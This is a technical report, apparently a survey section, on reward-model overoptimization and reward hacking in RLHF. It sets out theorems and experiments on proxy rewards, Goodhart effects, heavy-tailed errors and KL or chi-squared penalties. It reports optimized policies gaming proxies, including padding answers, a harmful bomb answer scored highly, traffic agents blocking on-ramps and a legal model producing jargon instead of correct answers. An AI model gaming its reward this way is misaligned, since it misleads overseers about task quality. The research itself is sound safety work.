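In every row, length rises by 3 standard deviations, the fitted reward rises by 0.9, and the policy moves 4.5 nats from the base policy. A developer who monitors only those quantities can't tell the rows apart.

A correlation in the comparison data could easily fail to hold in the policy's own responses. The data might mix responses from several language models, with the better models writing answers that are both longer and more accurate. But a longer answer from any one model may just be padded. The reward model would learn from the differences between models to score longer answers higher, and the policy would exploit this by padding its own.

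If the correlation is the same in both places, the fitted weight in the straight-line approximation is ρ − 0.2, so the true reward changes by s·(ρ − 0.2)², which is never negative. Optimizing the reward model therefore still helps even when it rewards a feature that raters dislike.

### What the first step guarantees

Part of this reassurance survives without normal distributions, and even without raters who agree with one another. The result and its proof are worked here from the first-order condition and the covariance theorem. It has two conditions:

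- For each prompt, both responses in a pair are independent draws from the base policy.
- The reward model can multiply all its scores by a constant, as any model with a linear final layer can.

Let Δ be the difference in fitted reward between y and y′, and ω the probability that raters choose y. At a minimum of the log loss, multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above or below 1 can't reduce the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to that number to zero gives

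average of ω·Δ = average of σ(Δ)·Δ.

Because either response is equally likely to come first, Δ averages to zero, so the right-hand side also equals the average of (σ(Δ) − 1/2)·Δ. The two factors always have the same sign, so this is never negative. For the left-hand side, let b(y) be the rate at which y wins against responses from the base policy. Swapping y and y′ turns the average of ω·r(y′) into the average of (1 − b)·r, and the left-hand side becomes 2·Cov(b, r). It follows that

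Cov(b, r) ≥ 0,

with equality only if the fitted reward is the same for all responses to a prompt. By the weak-pressure formula, the first step of optimization cannot lower the average win rate against the base policy.

The proof holds even if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't, and even if the reward model lacks the right features. Omitted features, cycles and disagreement between raters can make the first step less useful, but they can't make it lose comparisons on average. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, only strengthens the inequality. But the average is over prompts as well as responses, so the policy can get worse on some prompts while improving on others.

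The result can fail without the condition on pairs. In the DPO example dominated by comparisons between the good response and the worst one, the fitted rewards ranked the best response last. If the base policy produces all three responses equally often, these rewards covary negatively with both the true reward and the win rate, so even an infinitesimal optimization step lowers both. Drawing pairs independently from that policy would make all three pairings equally common and avoid the reversal.

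A policy's win rate can also rise while average utility falls. In the Pell Grant example with customers who follow the Bradley-Terry model, a policy that initially omits the grant information half the time omits it 58 percent of the time at s = 1. Its win rate against the base policy rises to 50.7 percent, and average utility falls by 0.10.

Optimization can raise the win rate while lowering the average true reward, even when all raters share the same true reward. Suppose a polished style is worth 1 and a dangerous recommendation is worth −1,000. Half of the base policy's answers are polished, and 1 in 500 of the polished answers is dangerous, while none of the plain ones are. A polished answer beats a plain one 73 percent of the time, although polished answers are worse by 1 unit on average. If the reward model can represent only style, optimizing it at s = 1 raises the win rate against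 the base policy to 55 percent and lowers the average true reward by 0.23.

Fitting a reward model counts wins, which also explains a counterexample in Shapira and colleagues' paper. They prove that if the reward model can express the raters' preferences exactly, the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. That average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. With a misspecified reward model, the equality no longer holds. In their example of four responses, the average log-odds favor agreement by 0.32, but the fitted reward favors correction by 0.07. The positive log-odds come mostly from one pair in which raters choose the agreeing response 98 to 2. The agreeing responses win only 48 percent of the comparisons in the example,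 so the fitted reward favors the correcting ones.

### How later steps fail

The guarantee covers only the first step because the fit is an average over the base policy's responses, and optimization moves the policy away from them. A one-feature example, also worked out for this report, shows how the gain disappears. Suppose a feature x has a standard normal distribution under the base policy and the true reward is u = x − 0.25x². Increasing x raises the true reward up to x = 2 and lowers it after that, much as adding detail improves an explanation only up to a point. The reward model can only be linear in x. Because the distribution is symmetric around zero, x² is uncorrelated with x, so the fitted line has a slope of 1 and does not capture the downturn.

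Optimization at pressure s moves the mean of x to s. The true reward then changes by s − 0.25s², and the KL divergence is s²/2 nats.

| s | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in fitted reward | Gain in true reward | Cov(u, r) under the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | −3 | −2 |

The gain peaks at 2 nats and falls to zero by 8 nats. In the last column, the covariance between true and fitted reward starts at 1 under the base policy, reaches zero at the peak, and is negative after that. Only 2.3 percent of the base policy's responses lie beyond x = 2, so the comparisons contain little evidence about the region where increasing x lowers the true reward. If the developer collected new comparisons at s = 2 and refitted the line, its slope would be zero and optimization would stop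 there.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this loss of correlation. It calls a reward function a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy, which by the covariance theorem is the condition for the first small optimization step to raise the true reward. It defines reward hacking as occurring when the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

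They tested the definition in five settings. In a traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on total commuting time. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but the optimized policy used its self-driving cars to block highway on-ramps, so highway traffic moved fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In a language-model setting, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, optimizing a smaller one without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best KL penalty they tried, it rose to 16.81. In all five settings, the correlation was positive under the base policy but no longer held under unpenalized optimization.

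Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true reward. Let c be the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/c) · (gain in fitted reward − √((1 − c²)·χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from the base policy, a measure that penalizes improbable responses much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the quadratic example c is 0.94, and the bound stays above zero until about 1.7 nats. That is close to the actual peak, although the bound uses nothing about the shape of the true reward except the correlation. For a policy that has moved further, a high correlation under the base policy guarantees nothing.

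The quadratic example could leave the impression that the harm takes many nats to arrive. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a case in which it arrives much sooner. The fitted reward is 60 percent the response's true acceptability and 40 percent a spurious feature, and there are three possible responses:

| Response | Base policy | True acceptability | Fitted reward |
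|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Average acceptability starts at 0.743, and fitted reward and acceptability covary positively because A scores higher than B on both. Under unlimited optimization pressure, the policy returns only C, and acceptability falls to 0.4. According to the formula for the optimal policy, acceptability first rises to about 0.86 at 0.6 nats, as B disappears, then falls back to its starting value at 1.1 nats, when C makes up 31 percent of the output. The values of s at these two points are large (29 and 121) only because the scores are so close together.

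True reward doesn't always rise and then fall as optimization increases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest exception, a fitted reward that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is off by the same amount, so the ranking is still correct and best-of-N under the fitted reward cannot systematically lower the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four shapes for the true-reward curve: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start.

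Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the curve turns at most once for any bounded true reward, under best-of-N and a broad class of similar methods, but this is too strong as stated. Let the fitted reward x be standard normal under the base policy, and let the true reward be 1 + sin x, which stays between 0 and 2. Their conditions cover this case, yet the average true reward at pressure s is 1 + 0.61·sin s, which keeps rising and falling as s increases. The conclusion holds if the average true reward among responses with a given fitted reward turns at most once as the fitted reward increases. This matters in practice because Khalaf and colleagues use the single turning point to search for the best amount of optimization. A developer who sees the true reward start to fall can't be sure that the best point has passed unless they have some reason to expect a single peak.

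### When optimization sacrifices an omitted feature

If an omitted feature is statistically independent of the fitted reward under the base policy, its covariance with exp(s·r) is zero at every s, so optimization leaves its average unchanged from the base policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an experiment by Wahi with a similar outcome. An automatic change to a prompt raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by mimicking the expected wording, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

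Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a model with a much worse outcome, in which optimization uses up whatever the reward function omits. The state of the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U increases strictly with each of them. A constraint function C limits which states are feasible. It also increases strictly with each attribute, so raising any attribute uses resources. A robot receives a proxy for U that depends on fewer than L attributes, and it raises the proxy's value until it can go no further.

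Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum. This holds even if the robot isn't hostile to the omitted attribute and the proxy is a good measure of the attributes it contains.

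Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put revenue and engagement in the proxy because those are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, no attribute can go below zero, and the system moves along the limit of what is feasible. (These starting values are chosen here for easy arithmetic.)

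| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain why the early steps help in terms of an attribute's sensitivity, which is the utility it yields per unit of resources at the current state. At the start, revenue and engagement have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two attributes have 0.07, so moving resources toward the proxy's attributes raises utility. They prove that if the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes and the robot wastes nothing, utility rises within some neighborhood of the starting point. By the second row of the table, all four sensitivities are equal, so the guarantee no longer applies.

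Utility in this example never falls below 14.14, because the attributes stop at zero. The second theorem concerns losses without limit. It states that two conditions are equivalent:

- For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- For every level u, every increasing proxy that omits something, and every omitted attribute, complete optimization pushes utility down to u or below, provided that the attribute's minimum is low enough.

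Roughly, compactness means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. It fails when attributes can be traded one for one without limit. For example, if utility and resource use are both the sum of the attributes, the robot can keep raising revenue and lowering diversity by the same amount without changing total utility. Compactness typically holds when each further unit of an attribute adds less utility or uses more resources.

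The recommender example doesn't quite fit the theorem, because a sum of squares increases with an attribute only while the attribute is positive. An exponential constraint does fit. Suppose utility is still the sum of the four attributes, the sum of their exponentials can be at most 4, and all four start at zero. If diversity and well-being fall to −2, revenue and engagement can rise to 0.62 each, and utility is −2.75. If diversity and well-being fall to −5, revenue and engagement can reach 0.69 each, and utility is −8.6. Going from −2 to −5 therefore raises the proxy by only 0.13 while lowering utility by almost 6. Revenue and engagement can never both pass 0.693, but the robot continues to give up diversity and well-being for ever smaller gains.

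Optimization lowers the omitted attributes instead of just ignoring them because all the attributes share a constraint. C increases with every attribute, so lowering an omitted one always leaves room to raise those in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remove this link by requiring the robot to hold the omitted attributes at their starting values. If the proxy is the person's utility with those values filled in, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in utility.

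For a chatbot, the shared resource might be space. Suppose answers can have at most ten sentences, and the reward model scores how reassuring they are but not whether they include safety warnings. Reassuring sentences can replace filler at first, but once the filler is gone, each additional one displaces a warning. Reassurance and warnings may well be uncorrelated across the base policy's answers, which contain filler, but strongly negatively correlated among the highest-scoring answers, which don't. A covariance measured under the base policy would therefore not reveal the conflict. The length limit affects accuracy less, because a true sentence takes no more room than a false one, though checking it may take computation that the policy could use for something else.

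The theorems also assume complete optimization with no KL penalty, and they don't account for how probable each state was initially. With a penalty, the policy stops at some finite s, where a response that sacrifices everything the reward model omits may be too improbable under the base policy to matter. The resource model therefore describes the direction in which strong optimization pushes omitted features that compete with kept ones, and the covariance theorem gives how far they move at a given s.

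## When a small fitting error permits a large loss

Developers usually judge a reward model by its average error on held-out data from the same source as its training data. Optimization then shifts the policy toward other responses, where the errors can be large even if that average is low. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that judging a reward model by the KL-regularized policy it produces amounts to a prediction problem under the base policy, with each response weighted exponentially by its reward. If the weight is exp(s × reward) and s = 3, a response that scores 2 points above another counts about 400 times as much.

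### Error-regret mismatch

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) says a reward model has an error-regret mismatch when its average error on the training distribution is low but the policy optimized for it has high regret. Regret measures how far a policy's average true reward falls below the best possible, scaled from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. The paper calls a training distribution safe if optimizing any reward model with an average error below ε gives a policy with regret below L.

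Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to build a bomb. In the training data, 90 percent of the answers are refusals, with a true reward of 1, and 10 percent are harmful, with a true reward of 0. One answer in a million is harmful and has a cat emoji in place of every space, an example from Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper. If the reward model scores every other answer correctly but gives the emoji answer slightly more than 1, its average error is about one in a million. A policy that maximizes this reward with no penalty returns only the emoji answer, so its regret is 1.

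The positive result is that any training distribution that gives every response some probability is safe for a small enough ε. For a single prompt, with error measured as a fraction of the range of the true reward, it is enough that

ε < (L/√2) · (probability of the rarest response in the data).

A better proof could relax this threshold by at most a factor of √2. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token responses, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰, and no reward model will ever be that accurate.

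The negative result starts with a fixed ε. By the construction in the emoji example, a training distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the distribution gives that policy's responses a total probability below ε. Changing the data may not help. Suppose there are 1,000 non-overlapping styles of harmful answer. Their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at least one style has a probability of 0.001 or less, and no dataset is safe at ε = 0.001.

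These worst-case results show that a bad reward model with a low error exists, but Fluri and colleagues leave open how often training produces one. Misspecification is some reason for concern, because fitting drops features that are rare in the data, however serious they are. A model with no feature for the emoji style has to score answers in that style by their other features, and its training loss hardly depends on whether those scores are sensible.

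### What a KL penalty changes

Fluri and colleagues also prove that, for regularized optimization, a small enough error guarantees that the optimized policy has less regret than the base policy, unless the base policy is already optimal for the true reward with the penalty. But they show that for any fixed error, the guarantee still fails if a bad enough response is rare enough.

With the penalty, at s = 1, a score slightly above 1 no longer does any harm in the emoji example, because the emoji answer starts from such a low probability. It needs a much higher score to make up 99 percent of the output, and the table gives that score for different starting probabilities. The base policy matches the training data, and refusals stay at 90 percent.

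| Probability of the emoji answer | Average error needed, no penalty | Score needed at s = 1 | Average error needed at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 14.7 | 0.0015 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 19.3 | 0.000019 |

The score the answer needs rises with the logarithm of its rarity, so making the answer 100 times rarer adds only 4.6 to that score. The average error is the score times the answer's probability, so it still shrinks toward zero as the answer gets rarer. The mistake barely raises the log loss either. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and both responses in a pair come from the base policy, the reward model in the last row has an excess loss of only 0.000025 nats per comparison.

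A cap on scores would help more. If no response could score above 2, fewer than 3 in a million responses at s = 1 would be the emoji answer in the last row. The cap would have to be proportional to 1/s, because at s = 20 the emoji answer would make up most of the output even with a score of 2.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In the emoji example, a single response has an absurd score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider the case where scores have no upper limit. They write the fitted reward as the true reward plus an error and ask how quickly large values become rare under the base policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0, as with a power law, and light-tailed otherwise, as with a normal distribution.

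Their first theorem says that if the fitted reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average fitted reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from the base policy as close to zero as you like. To build it, choose a high threshold t and raise the share of responses that score above t to 10/t. These responses score at least t, so they add about 10 or more to the average. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

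(10/t) · ln(1/q),

where q is the probability of exceeding t under the base policy. If q = t⁻³, then ln(1/q) is 3·ln t, which grows much more slowly than t, and the cost vanishes. The table compares this power law with an exponential tail, q = e^(−t), and a normal one.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL, power law | KL, exponential | KL, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 500 |
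| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

In the last row of the power-law column, 99.999 percent of the output is what the base policy would have produced. If the true reward has light tails, a KL divergence this small can't noticeably raise its average. The fitted reward grows without bound while the true reward ends up no higher than the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

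The formula for the optimal policy fails for a heavy-tailed reward because its constant Z, the average of exp(s·r) under the base policy, is infinite at every s above zero. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum, however large β is. The result of training then depends on the algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, which might allow the true reward to rise as well.

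The result reverses if the tails are light and the error is independent of the true reward. The factor exp(s·r) splits into exp(s·u) and exp(s·error), and under independence the second factor has no effect on the distribution of u. The true reward therefore has the same distribution as if the developer had optimized it directly at the same s. Loosening the KL penalty raises the average true reward, which grows without limit if the true reward has no upper limit. (An optimal policy exists at every s only if the tails fall faster than any exponential, as normal tails do.) Some of the KL divergence goes toward raising the error instead of the true reward, but this doesn't make the policy worse.

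This contrast doesn't depend on using KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that keeps only the base policy's responses that score above a threshold, which is close to what best-of-N does when N is large. If the error is independent of the true reward, then as the threshold rises, the average true reward returns to the base level when the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, but grows without limit when the error's tail falls faster than any exponential.

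*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes the pattern, optimization remains useful when the goal has the heavier tail, and the outlook worsens as the discrepancy's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

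### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the chatbot's text. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but were still consistent with a light-tailed distribution.

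Random samples give little information about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm designed to find adversarial prompts. The best sequence scored 2.24, but its probability under Llama was about e^(−1340). A policy that returned it 1 percent of the time would diverge from the base policy by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Keeping only the highest-scoring ordinary responses would raise average reward far more for the same divergence.

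This is fairly good evidence that these two models don't have the kind of tail that makes catastrophic Goodhart easy. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, since both are small by current standards and a better search might find higher scores. The measurements also cover the fitted reward, which is the true reward plus the error, rather than the error alone, though a light-tailed sum of two heavy-tailed parts would be unusual. A developer worried about the tail can bound the reward, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart. But bounding has a drawback when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. In the paper's example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to care about enormous gains or losses.

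### Projection error is not independent noise

The reassuring half of the theory requires errors that are independent of the true reward. A misspecified reward model doesn't produce errors of this kind. In the straight-line approximation, with pairs drawn from the base policy, fitting makes the leftover u − r uncorrelated with r. The error r − u is then negatively correlated with the true reward:

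Cov(r − u, u) = −Var(r − u).

This can be zero only if the error is the same for every response. On average, the reward model overrates bad responses and underrates good ones, because it leaves out part of what makes them bad or good. In the example of dangerous drug recommendations, a reward model that ignores danger makes its largest errors on the responses with the lowest true reward.

Fitting makes the leftover uncorrelated with the fitted reward r under the base policy, but not necessarily independent of it. If the two were independent, every gain in the fitted reward would bring an equal gain in the true reward. In the earlier example with u = x − 0.25x², the leftover −0.25x² has a light tail but is an exact function of x, so the harm grows as the policy increases x.

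Kwa and colleagues recognize that independence probably fails in practice, and they suggest that dependence between error and true reward explains why experiments find overoptimization even though reward models appear to have light tails. They also show that a natural weaker assumption isn't enough. Let the true reward be standard normal, and let the error be normal with a variance of 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error then averages zero at every level of true reward. But nearly all the very high scores come from responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, so strong selection can't push the average above 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because within that range a higher true reward makes a very high score more likely. The conclusion that the average stays bounded is unaffected.)

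The theorem about heavy tails does not require independence, so its warning applies to the projection error of a misspecified reward model. The reassuring result does not carry over, because it requires independence.

### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared bound

Laidlaw and colleagues do not assume independence. Their correlated proxies need only have a positive correlation c with the true reward under the base policy. A low mean squared error under that policy is enough to ensure this, because if the error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then c is at least 1 − ε.

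Their lower bound on the true reward, which the previous section used, has a short proof. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and subtract c times the true reward from the fitted reward. What remains is the part of the fitted reward that the true reward can't predict linearly, and its variance is 1 − c². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Therefore

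gain in fitted reward − c · gain in true reward ≤ √((1 − c²)·χ²),

and rearranging gives the bound.

The chi-squared divergence appears because variance limits how far an average can move only when the new policy doesn't concentrate on responses that were improbable under the old one. χ² measures this concentration by averaging the ratio of new to old probability, while KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. In the power-law example, the KL divergence falls toward zero as t rises, but χ² is about 100t and rises from 10,000 to 100 million down the table. No bound that uses only KL divergence and the correlation could cover this case.

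For the one-in-a-million emoji answer at s = 1, the fitted and true rewards have a correlation of 0.998 under the base policy. The optimized policy is 13.6 nats from the base policy, but χ² is about 980,000. The true reward falls by almost exactly the 3.0 standard deviations that the bound permits.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a related bound for rewards between 0 and 1. The average error under the optimized policy is at most the root-mean-square error on the training distribution times √(1 + χ²), where χ² here is the divergence from the reward model's training distribution, including its prompts. With a training error of 0.1 and χ² = 3, the fitted reward can overstate the policy's average true reward by at most 0.2. At χ² = 99, the limit is 1, the whole range of the reward.

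*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to Rényi divergences, which approach KL divergence as their order approaches 1 and equal ln(1 + χ²) at order 2. It shows that bounding a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards where bounding KL divergence does not.

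None of these bounds guarantees an improvement. For every correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy improves both rewards but their lower bound is not above zero for any policy. In their language-model experiment, the best χ² penalty gave a median true reward of 16.94, only slightly above the 16.81 with the best KL penalty. The penalties differed more clearly in how much results varied across random seeds. As judged by another language model, the policies trained with χ² beat the base policy in 52 to 54 percent of comparisons, while the range with KL was 12 to 54 percent because one run ended in reward hacking.

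For tasks with many steps, what the penalty compares also matters. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gives slightly smaller doses at each step keeps its actions close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in the states and actions that the policy reaches improved on the base policy there, while penalizing differences in actions alone did not. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

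### Errors that speed up learning

The theorems so far describe the policy that optimization would eventually reach. Training takes a path to get there, and along that path some errors in the reward help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. In their simplest setting, each response has its own logit, the number that the policy exponentiates to get a probability. The logit changes at the rate

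probability of the response · (its score − average score).

Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 percent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 percent, and many bad ones, each with a reward of −1, share the remaining 79 percent. The average reward is −0.62. The best response's logit then grows at a rate of 0.016 and the mediocre one's at 0.284, about 18 times as fast. The best response becomes even rarer, and progress nearly stops because the policy comes to produce the mediocre one almost every time.

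If the reward model instead wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response scores above the average, so its probability rises from the start. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is initially rare enough. The size of an error therefore doesn't determine its effect. An error of 1.8 on a fifth of the policy's output speeds up learning here, while an average error of 0.000019 in the emoji example is enough to ruin the optimal policy.

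They also prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses have almost no effect during a training run of limited length. This is compatible with the result from Fluri and colleagues because the two results concern different policies. The emoji answer dominates the optimal policy, but a sample of 100,000 responses from the base policy would have only about a 10 percent chance of including it. This protection is fragile because the probability below which a response counts as rare enough shrinks exponentially with the length of training. A network that learns to favor similar responses can also make the emoji answer more likely before ever producing it.

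The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy much simpler than a neural network, so experiments are needed to test whether the results hold more widely. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints per prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start of training, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only for satisfying both could lead it to learn both. Some pairs of constraints showed the opposite pattern.

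They also adjusted the usual accuracy measure for reward models to focus on harmful errors, so it ignores misrankings in which every worse response scores below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four language models, the adjusted measure typically predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, with another reward model standing in for the true reward. But the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so even the adjusted measure is a poor guide to how a reward model will perform.

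### What each theorem assumes and guarantees

| Result | Assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fluri and colleagues, small error | Every response has some probability in the data; error below a threshold set by the rarest response | Regret below L; with a penalty, less regret than the base policy |
| Fluri and colleagues, fixed error | Some bad policy's responses are rare enough in the data | A reward model with that error and a high-regret optimal policy exists, with or without a penalty |
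| Kwa and colleagues, heavy tails | Heavy-tailed fitted reward, light-tailed true reward; no independence needed | Some policies have unlimited fitted reward, almost no KL divergence and no gain in true reward |
| Kwa and colleagues, light tails | Light-tailed error, independent of an unbounded, light-tailed true reward | True reward grows without limit as the KL penalty loosens |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Positive correlation under the base policy | A lower bound on the gain in true reward, which weakens as χ² grows |
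| Tang and colleagues | Rewards between 0 and 1; finite χ² from the training distribution | Average error after optimization at most the training error times √(1 + χ²) |
| Shang and colleagues, mediocre responses | Separate logits, exact gradients, one prompt; best response initially rare enough | Scoring a mediocre response low can save an arbitrarily long training time |
| Shang and colleagues, rare responses | Softmax policy, exact gradients, one prompt; errors only on responses that are initially rare enough | Almost the same policy as with the true reward, for a limited training time |

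## Experiments in which the true reward is known

Testing the theory of overoptimization requires measuring the true reward of thousands of responses as optimization proceeds, and human judgments are too expensive for that. In many experiments, researchers therefore replace people with a large reward model, called the gold model, and define the true reward as its score. They fit a smaller reward model to the gold model's labels on pairs of responses, then optimize against the smaller model while tracking both models' scores.

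This design isolates the gap between a fitted reward and the function that produced its labels. But the gold model is a scalar reward, which excludes several kinds of misspecification. Its labels contain no systematic cycles, rater disagreements or hidden context, since each label depends only on text that the smaller model also receives. The smaller model can miss a feature only because it has too little capacity or data to compute something that the gold model computes. If the gold reward doesn't reflect something people care about, such as avoiding subtle factual errors, the experiment records no loss when the policy gets worse at it.

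### The first overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and fitted models with 3 million to 3 billion. In the main experiment, they trained each fitted model on 90,000 comparisons, always labeling the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each fitted model, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

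The fitted reward kept rising while the true reward rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, two formulas describe the gain in true reward:

best-of-N: d·(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d·(a − b·ln d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the fitted model and differ between the two methods.

The best-of-N formula has the form that the earlier quadratic example predicts. In that example, pressure s produced a gain of s − 0.25s² at a KL divergence of s²/2. Substituting s = √2·d gives

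gain = d·(1.41 − 0.5·d).

That calculation was for the KL-regularized policy. For best-of-N, the gain follows from the mean and variance of the largest of N normal draws. The gain stays within 0.02 of d·(1.49 − 0.47·d) from N = 2 to N = 1,000 and peaks near N = 30.

Many kinds of error could produce a loss that grows with the square of d, so the agreement doesn't prove that the same mechanism is at work. But Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then accurately predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They also point out that independent, normally distributed noise in the fitted reward could not cause the fall, which they attribute mainly to the policy producing responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

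Optimizing against larger fitted models led to less overoptimization. The coefficient b shrank smoothly as the number of parameters grew. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every size, so the benefit of size came from the smaller b. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where ln d = a/b − 1, so even a small reduction in b can move the peak to a much larger d.

Other changes made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher true reward and gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

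Reward models of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and repeating the data made little difference. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

One of the paper's examples shows the limits of a gold model. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned the usual answer, "A sponge", which had a true reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34, and best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55. The pothole is therefore the best of the three answers by the experiment's definition.

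*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the rise and fall is consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes it as the recurring shape of RLHF training runs.

The true reward does not always rise at first, however. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy reward, where the true reward was whether its answers were correct. The correlation between the two rewards stayed near zero during training and was often negative, so the covariance theorem gives no reason to expect an early gain. Accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points, while answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

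### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K)).

Their derivation treats the rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A random fraction p of the responses suits each prompt. Two limits then apply:

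- A policy within K nats of the base policy can gain at most σ√(2K), however much it knows about the rewards.
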